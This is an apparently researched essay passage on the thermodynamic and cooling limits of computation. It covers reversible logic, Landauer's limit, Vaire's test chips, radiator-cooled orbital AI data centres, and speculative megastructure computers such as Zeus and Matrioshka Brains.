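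Reversible machines have a smaller advantage if the machine can spread out. Frank and Knight consider simulations of a three-dimensional grid, like those DeBenedictis studied. If the grid becomes a hundred times as wide and the machine can grow only in proportion, each step takes a hundred times as long on an irreversible machine and ten times as long on a reversible one. If the processors can move further apart to shed their heat, each step takes at least 4.6 times as long on an irreversible machine. Frank and Knight describe a reversible design that takes about 3.2 times as long, and their analysis doesn't rule out one that takes as little as 1.9 times as long.

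### How much entropy a coolant can carry

Frank and Knight express cooling in bits of entropy per second. Removing one bit of entropy at temperature T means removing kT ln 2 of heat. The last column below gives their figures in watts at 300 kelvin.

| Cooling method | Bits per second per square centimetre | Watts per square centimetre |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted bits sent out as data through optical fibre | 10^13 | 3 × 10^-8 |
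| Ordinary chip package | 3.5 × 10^22 | 100 |
| Drexler's branching pipes | 3.8 × 10^24 | 11,000 |
| Material carrying one bit per atom-sized volume, at 1 metre per second | 10^26 | 290,000 |
| The same material at a tenth of the speed of light | 3 × 10^33 | 9 × 10^12 |
| Quantum limit for matter as dense as water, at the same speed | 5 × 10^40 | 1.4 × 10^20 |

Nobody knows how to build anything like the last two.

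With enough layers of circuits, a reversible machine overtakes an irreversible one that has the same cooling. If the cooling removes F bits per second from each square centimetre, and an irreversible operation releases S bits, the number of reversible devices needed under each square centimetre is F × b/S², with b now in bits. For 1997 chips in ordinary packages, that came to about 200 layers, with a total thickness of 0.21 millimetres. To overtake ideal irreversible logic cooled by the coolant that moves at 1 metre per second, reversible circuits made of 1997 transistors would need a thickness of four times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, while Drexler's rod logic would need 2.8 microns.

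Better cooling speeds up irreversible machines more than reversible ones. Doubling F doubles the speed of an irreversible machine but multiplies the speed of a reversible one by only 1.4.

By the same figures, reversible logic would help Kurzweil's cubic inch, but the cube would still have to run far more slowly than he assumed. Frank and Knight estimate that a very small transistor that switches by moving 100 electrons would release 1.2 bits of entropy per operation at a billion operations per second. At Kurzweil's trillion per second, it would release 1,200 bits, far more than the one bit released by erasing a bit. If cooling removed 100 watts per cubic centimetre, his transistors would have to run at about 5.5 million operations per second. By his estimate of a human brain's capacity, the cube would then match 550 brains instead of 100 million. That is still more than 3,000 times what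 it could do at 1 picojoule per calculation.

### The cheapest speed

Slower processors save energy, but a buyer needs more of them. In *A Future Of Pipes*, Hanson gives a short proof of where the best balance lies. Let N processors run at speed s, so that they do N × s units of computing. The hardware costs p × N, and energy and cooling cost q × N × s², because the heat from each processor rises with the square of its speed. The cost of a unit of computing is

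p/s + q × s,

which is lowest when p = q × s². The two parts of the bill are then equal. The lowest cost is 2√(pq), so halving the price of hardware makes computing only 30 percent cheaper.

This is why Hanson expects pipes to fill about half of a computer city. But equal spending doesn't imply equal volume, since a litre of chips costs far more than a litre of pipe, and some of the energy budget pays for power stations elsewhere. Cooling would fill half the space if the designer wanted the smallest machine. Running k times slower takes k times as many chips to do the same work but produces a kth of the heat, and the total volume is smallest when the chips and the cooling take up equal space.

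The human-equivalent share of a Rubin GPU has 0.8 cubic centimetres of chip and gives off 1.1 kilowatts, so it needs 1.1 litres for cooling at 1 kilowatt per litre. If a reversible version matched those figures at full speed, then slowed 37 times it would need 30 cubic centimetres of chip to do the same work and 30 for cooling, about four tablespoons in total. It would also need as much silicon as 23 GPUs.

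### Test chips

While at MIT, Frank created the first general-purpose computer chip based entirely on reversible principles. The power supply is the hardest part to make efficient, because it has to raise and lower the voltage gradually and take energy back without wasting much of it. For this, Vaire uses a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth as in a pendulum. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* measures performance by a recovery factor, the energy the logic uses in a cycle divided by the energy lost as heat. An ordinary chip has a factor of 1 because it loses all the energy it uses as heat.

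Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, cut heat by a factor of 1.77 in an array of capacitors and 1.41 in an adder, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*. The chip ran at 500 megahertz. A factor of 1.41 means 29 percent less heat, which is consistent with the saving of about 30 percent that TechRadar's *More like a pendulum than a hammer* reports for tests in August 2025.

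Vaire had hoped for more. Kahn (2025) reported in May 2025 that, according to the company, initial tests suggested many computations would need half the electricity, the same factor of 2 that its simulations predicted. Earley told eeNews Europe (*Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*) that the team had kept the logic simple and concentrated on the resonator, and that the second chip would focus more on logic. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept.

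Some people expect much larger savings, as the title of Fanatical Futurist's *Reversible computing breakthroughs could reduce AI energy consumption x4000 fold* (2025) shows. Slower switching alone would raise the adder's factor from 1.41 to 4,000 only if the adder ran at about 180 kilohertz instead of 500 megahertz, so most of the gain would have to come from better circuits.

Simulations suggest that newer transistors will help. Pyrzowski, Łukowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic*, simulated gates that recover part of their energy, using TSMC's 16-nanometre process. Single gates used up to 3.83 times less energy than ordinary ones, and an adder up to 5.3 times less. The best supply voltage had a nearly triangular waveform, without the flat top of Vaire's. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with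 a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) identifies three losses in such gates that gradual charging doesn't prevent, including needless charging of a gate's output. Sandia National Laboratories, where Frank used to work, has simulated a fully adiabatic style of logic, according to Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency*.

### Leakage, clocks and extra parts

Transistors leak current even when switched off, and running them more slowly gives them more time to leak during each operation. If each gate in the 1997 example leaked 10 nanoamps, it would lose 6 × 10^-16 joules in 60 nanoseconds, exactly as much as gradual charging wastes. Running any slower would increase the total heat per operation. The √(AV) law therefore stops holding once a machine is so large that its devices would have to run below their most efficient speed. Beyond that size, the machine's total speed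 grows only in proportion to its surface area.

Frank replies in *A technology independent model for nanoscale logic devices* that leakage sets no fundamental minimum. Designers could encode each bit more redundantly and raise the device's quality factor, which compares the energy it stores with the energy it loses per cycle. But more redundant bits would probably take up more room.

The circuits that generate the ramps also lose energy. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for converting ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones, warns that these losses can determine whether the whole system saves any energy. Ice River's recovery factors partly address this concern, because they compare the resonator's own losses with those of a conventional driver.

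Markov argues that conventional chips would gain little from reversible logic because they lose 30 to 60 percent of their energy in wires and in the repeaters that boost signals along them. If that loss stayed the same, eliminating all the rest would reduce the heat by a factor of 1.7 to 3.3 at most. But gradual charging can work for wires too. Ice River distributes its ramps through a network without active repeaters, although the waveform weakens and distorts over long distances.

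Reversible circuits also need more parts. *RENESIS* lists extra devices and wiring, several supply waveforms with staggered timing, and spare bits to hold results that the circuit must later undo. Vaire calls the increase in area slight, while Hanninen, Snider and Lent (2014) say adiabatic circuits typically have considerable overhead. If a reversible design needed four times as many parts, the smallest version of the four-tablespoon computer would be twice as large.

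Perhaps the strongest competitor to a reversible chip is an ordinary chip that also runs slowly. Markov notes that conventional circuits at very low voltages may use 100 times less energy, a far bigger saving than any of these reversible chips or simulations has achieved. Lowering the voltage stops working when signals become too weak to stand out from thermal noise, whereas a reversible circuit can reduce its losses while keeping its signals strong.

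Cooling the chip doesn't avoid the Landauer limit for erased bits. Frank and Knight point out that the heat eventually has to enter the surroundings, so the temperature there sets the minimum energy. A refrigerator also takes up room. Markov describes superconducting reversible circuits that ran at 4 kelvin and lost less than the Landauer limit per operation, but they apparently could not be scaled up.

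### How far chips are from the Landauer limit

According to Fanatical Futurist, today's chips use more than a thousand times the limit to erase one bit, far below Earley's figure of 10^8 times. A Rubin GPU uses 1.1 picojoules for each useful 16-bit operation, about 380 million times the limit, but each operation involves many gates. Its 64-bit operations take about 55 picojoules each. Dividing that among the 20,000 gates that DeBenedictis assumed gives 2.7 femtojoules per gate, nearly a million times the limit. This includes each gate's share of the energy used by the wiring and memory.

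Hanson expected the energy per gate operation to fall to the Landauer limit around 2035. To do so, it would have to halve about every five months from Rubin's level.

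## Computers in a vacuum, cooled only by radiation

Every computer on Earth eventually passes its heat to air, water or the ground, but a computer in space can lose heat only by radiating it from its outer surface. Coolant can still carry heat from one part of the machine to another. At 300 kelvin, a black surface emits about 460 watts per square metre, so a 1-megawatt computer needs a radiating surface of about 2,200 square metres, the area of about eight tennis courts. Water flowing at 10 metres per second could carry about two million times as much heat through the same area.

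Fins don't get around this limit, because fins that face each other absorb much of each other's radiated heat. The best radiator is a thin flat panel, which radiates from both faces and has hardly any volume. A spherical machine without panels would need a volume of about 3,800 cubic metres to radiate a megawatt at 350 kelvin, while Vera Rubin racks that use a megawatt fill only about 7 cubic metres.

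Real radiators emit less heat than ideal ones because they aren't perfectly black and don't have a completely clear view of space. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, calculates that these two shortcomings reduce the output at 350 kelvin from 851 watts per square metre to 651. Near Earth, radiators also absorb sunlight and the planet's own infrared. If they absorb a fifth as much as they emit, they have to be 25 percent larger, and if they absorb two fifths, 67 percent larger. Turyshev's main example, a spacecraft that supplies 1 megawatt to its computers, has 2,500 square metres of radiators and 5,640 square metres of solar panels, so it needs more than twice as much area to collect power as to get rid of heat.

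### Hotter radiators

Because radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, a radiator at 385 kelvin needs only about two thirds of the area of one at 350. But 350 kelvin is already 77 degrees Celsius, and the chips have to be hotter than the radiator. According to *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), hotter chips leak more current, wear out sooner and have less margin for error in their timing. Water leaves Lenovo's GB300 rack at about 55 degrees Celsius. A panel at that temperature, with Turyshev's allowances, would emit only about 500 watts per square metre.

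A heat pump could keep the chips cool while the radiator runs hot. To move heat from 350 to 500 kelvin, even an ideal heat pump needs power equal to 43 percent of the heat it removes. The radiator could then be about a third of its original size, but the solar panels would have to be 43 percent larger. In Turyshev's example, this would save about 1,600 square metres of radiator and add about 2,400 square metres of solar panel.

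The advantage of a high temperature is smaller for a computer at the Landauer limit, because each erased bit then costs more energy. The number of bits that each square metre of a black surface can erase per second is the radiated power divided by the heat per bit:

σT⁴ ÷ (kT ln 2) = σT³ ÷ (k ln 2).

At 300 kelvin, each square metre of radiating surface can remove the heat from at most 1.6 × 10^23 bit erasures per second. Doubling the temperature allows eight times as many erasures from the same area but takes sixteen times the power, so it makes sense to run hot when space is scarce and cold when energy is. Present-day computers are far from this limit. At 1 picojoule per operation, human-equivalent hardware doing 10^15 operations per second needs about 2 square metres of surface at 300 kelvin. At the Landauer limit, with one erasure per operation, it would need less than a hundredth of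 a square millimetre.

### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to put AI data centres in orbits where the sun almost never sets. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's plan, Project Suncatcher. In its example, 81 satellites carrying Google's AI chips fly within a kilometre of a central point and communicate by laser. Heat pipes would carry heat to radiators, but the paper gives no area or weight for them and describes cooling as a critical challenge. According to the paper, satellites in denser formations could also block one another's outgoing heat.

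The paper estimates that a current Starlink communications satellite generates about 28 kilowatts. If each of the 81 satellites had that much power, the formation could run ten Vera Rubin racks. Each satellite would need roughly 70 square metres of radiator by Turyshev's ratio. PPC Land's *Google targets 2027 for space based AI computing prototype launch* reports that Google's prototype mission is meant to test cooling, among other things.

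The American company Starcloud has run a language model on an Nvidia GPU in orbit, as *Nvidia backed Starcloud trains first AI model in space* reports. The company plans a 5-gigawatt data centre with solar and cooling panels measuring about 4 kilometres by 4. Sunlight delivers 21.8 gigawatts to a square of that size, so solar cells would have to cover all of it and convert 23 percent of the light. Starcloud has claimed that its radiators could shed 633 watts per square metre, which is plausible for panels near room temperature that radiate from both faces. At that rate, shedding 5 gigawatts would take 7.9 square kilometres of panels, half the area of the solar cells.

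Five gigawatts would run about 1.6 million GPUs at the power a Vera Rubin rack uses per GPU. Their bare processor dies would have a total volume of 2 cubic metres, about that of a large wardrobe. Complete racks would fill a cube 33 metres wide, far smaller than panels that stretch for 4 kilometres.

SpaceX has the largest plans. IBM reports that SpaceX asked US regulators in February 2026 for permission to launch up to a million solar-powered satellites as an orbital data centre, and that Amazon petitioned the regulators to refuse. A design SpaceX showed in March would be longer than the 109-metre International Space Station.

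### How much the radiators weigh

Area costs little in empty space, but every square metre has to go up on a rocket. Estimates of the weight differ widely.

| Basis | Heat shed per kilogram | Radiator weight for 1 megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Radiators of the space station's generation | 13 watts | 77 tonnes |
| Turyshev | 40 to 200 watts | 5 to 25 tonnes |
| Forethought | 170 to 360 watts | 2.8 to 5.9 tonnes |
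| Tethered design | 400 watts | 2.5 tonnes |

Turyshev assumes that radiators weigh 2 to 10 kilograms per square metre, including pipes, supporting structure and puncture protection. The chance that no debris hits a radiator falls exponentially with the radiator's area and time in orbit. A large radiator therefore needs many separate sections, with valves to shut off any that leak, and these add weight.

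Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* argues, in reply to critics, that cooling is easier than people usually assume. Its figures rely on special coatings and light carbon-fibre panels. Prototypes have shown that the materials work, but nobody has deployed such radiators at the scale a data centre would need. The last row comes from *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025), in which a panel of 2 by 3 metres weighs 5 kilograms and sheds 2 kilowatts of heat. That panel is larger than electronics at 80 degrees Celsius would need. Its weight looks optimistic, because 0.8 kilograms per square metre is less than half of Turyshev's lowest figure.

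How much the radiators' mass matters depends on launch prices. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google give a current price of $3,600 per kilogram and think it could fall to $200 by the mid-2030s. Launching Turyshev's radiators would cost $18 million to $90 million per megawatt at the current price, and $1 million to $5 million at the lower one. For comparison, Turyshev puts the infrastructure of a data centre on the ground at $10 million to $40 million per megawatt. Forethought expects cooling hardware to account for only 2 to 5 percent of an orbital data centre's total cost.

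A satellite can save weight by doing without separate radiators. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a single satellite whose chips and radiators are spread over the same area as its solar cells, with copper links half a metre long. This can work because a black sheet that faces the sun and radiates from both sides settles at about 58 degrees Celsius, whether or not some of the energy passes through a chip first. But the chips have to be far apart. If the cells convert 22 percent of the sunlight, a square half a metre wide supplies only 75 watts, and a single 1,800-watt Rubin GPU would need 6 square metres.

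### Lloyd's one-litre computer

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd asks how fast a computer with a mass of 1 kilogram and a volume of 1 litre could run. Quantum mechanics allows a system with energy E at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. If the computer could use all the energy in its mass, it would reach 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Its memory, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion, would then consist of radiation at 587 million kelvin and hold about 2 × 10^31 bits.

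The computation could be reversible, but correcting errors requires removing the wrong bits. Lloyd assumes they leave as radiation at the temperature of the memory. A cube 10 centimetres wide would then emit 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the sun, and use up its own mass-energy in less than a nanosecond. Even that much radiation would remove only 7 × 10^40 bits per second, so the computer would overheat if more than about one operation in 10^10 went wrong. (The paper gives six times too many bits per square metre and a sixth of the cube's surface area, so the two mistakes cancel.) Lloyd concludes that the heat from errors is a reason to run well below the maximum speed.

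At this extreme, heat and the speed of light impose nearly the same limit, because the memory is made of radiation and errors can't leave it faster than light. A signal takes about 10^10 times as long to cross the computer as a bit takes to flip, and the computer can tolerate at most about one error per 10^10 operations. Compressing the computer would shorten the distance signals travel, until it became a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres. The black hole would compute just as fast, because its energy would be the same, but it could store only 4 × 10^16 bits.

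Lloyd also estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, storing one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10^40 operations per second. At 300 kelvin, the surface of a one-litre cube radiates only 28 watts, enough to remove the heat from 10^22 erasures per second. The computer could therefore erase at most one bit in every 10^18 operations.

### Sandberg's planet-sized machines

Sandberg sketched three much larger computers in 1999.

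| | Zeus | Uranos | Chronos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Diamond sphere | Swarm of machines around a star | Sphere of quark matter |
| Radius | 9,000 kilometres | 150 million kilometres | 100 kilometres |
| Temperature | 4 kelvin | 395 kelvin | 10^9 kelvin |
| Power for computing | 10^10 watts | 3 × 10^25 watts | 7 × 10^39 watts |
| Bits erased per second | 2.6 × 10^32 | 7.9 × 10^45 | 7 × 10^53 |

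Zeus is nearly twice as massive as the Earth but runs on the output of a few large power stations. Gravity limits its size, because a diamond sphere with a radius of more than about 9,800 kilometres would crush its own centre. The speed of light limits how closely its parts can work together. Each processing node is 0.3 millimetres wide, the distance light travels in one picosecond clock tick. A signal takes 0.03 seconds to travel the length of the radius. Nearly all the interior is wiring, and the nodes fill only the outermost 1,350 metres, which helps with cooling because it puts the sources of heat close to the surface.

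Heat limits how many bits Zeus, Sandberg's planet-sized computer, can erase. Sandberg gives it 5 × 10^37 nodes, but only about 5 × 10^28 would fit in a sphere of the size he describes. At one operation per tick, that smaller number of nodes would do 5 × 10^40 operations per second and could erase only one bit for every 200 million operations, so nearly all the logic must be reversible. At 300 kelvin, the same sphere could erase 600,000 times as many bits, but it would need 46 million times the power. Sandberg suggests that a planet-sized computer could also have a ring of huge radiator sails in orbit, with pipes leading down to the surface.

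Uranos can erase far more bits because it has a star's energy and an enormous surface. (Sandberg assumes that it converts 30 percent of the star's output, which would give four times the power in the table.) It is as far from its star as the flat sheet near Earth is from the Sun, but it is hotter because a complete shell reabsorbs the heat that its inner side radiates. Signals between distant nodes take 11 minutes on average.

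Chronos fails because of gravity before heat becomes a problem. Its core contains 5 × 10^35 kilograms, which would form a black hole if packed within a radius of about 740,000 kilometres, slightly more than the sun's. Sandberg relies on rapid rotation to prevent collapse, but a sphere with a radius of 100 kilometres could not spin fast enough even if its equator moved at the speed of light.

### Bradbury's nested shells

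Robert Bradbury argues in *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999) that a solid planet-sized computer would melt if it used all of a star's power, and that pumping coolant through it would waste most of its energy. He proposed instead a set of nested shells around the star, which he called a Matrioshka Brain after the Russian dolls. Each shell runs on the waste heat of the next one in and radiates its own heat outward. The inner shells are made of materials that work when hot, and the outer ones of materials that work when cold.

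The need to radiate determines this structure, but the extra shells add less than they seem to. Suppose a star gives off L watts and each shell gets as much useful work from the heat as thermodynamics allows. A shell at temperature T₂ that receives heat from one at T₁ can then erase

(L ÷ k ln 2) × (1/T₂ − 1/T₁)

bits per second. Adding up all the shells cancels every temperature except the star's and that of the outermost shell. A single ideal shell as cold as the outermost one could therefore erase just as many bits. The nested design helps because real equipment is not ideal. Bradbury expected one shell to use about 30 percent of the star's energy, and several to use 80 to 90 percent.

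Colder shells erase more bits per joule but have to be much larger. Cooling the outermost shell from 395 to 40 kelvin allows ten times as many erasures, but the shell needs nearly 10,000 times the area and a radius about three times that of Neptune's orbit. A signal would take 27 hours to cross it, compared with 17 minutes for Uranos.

There may not be enough material for such a shell. Bradbury (1999), in *Reversible computing & MBrains*, expected the computers to weigh very little compared with their radiators and coolant. Sandberg estimates that the solar system outside the sun contains 1.7 × 10^26 kilograms of matter other than hydrogen and helium. Spread over a shell at 40 kelvin, this matter would weigh 64 grams per square metre, less than ordinary office paper. Turyshev's lightest radiator weighs 2 kilograms per square metre. At that weight, there would be enough matter for a shell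 at about 95 kelvin, nearly as wide as the orbit of Uranus.
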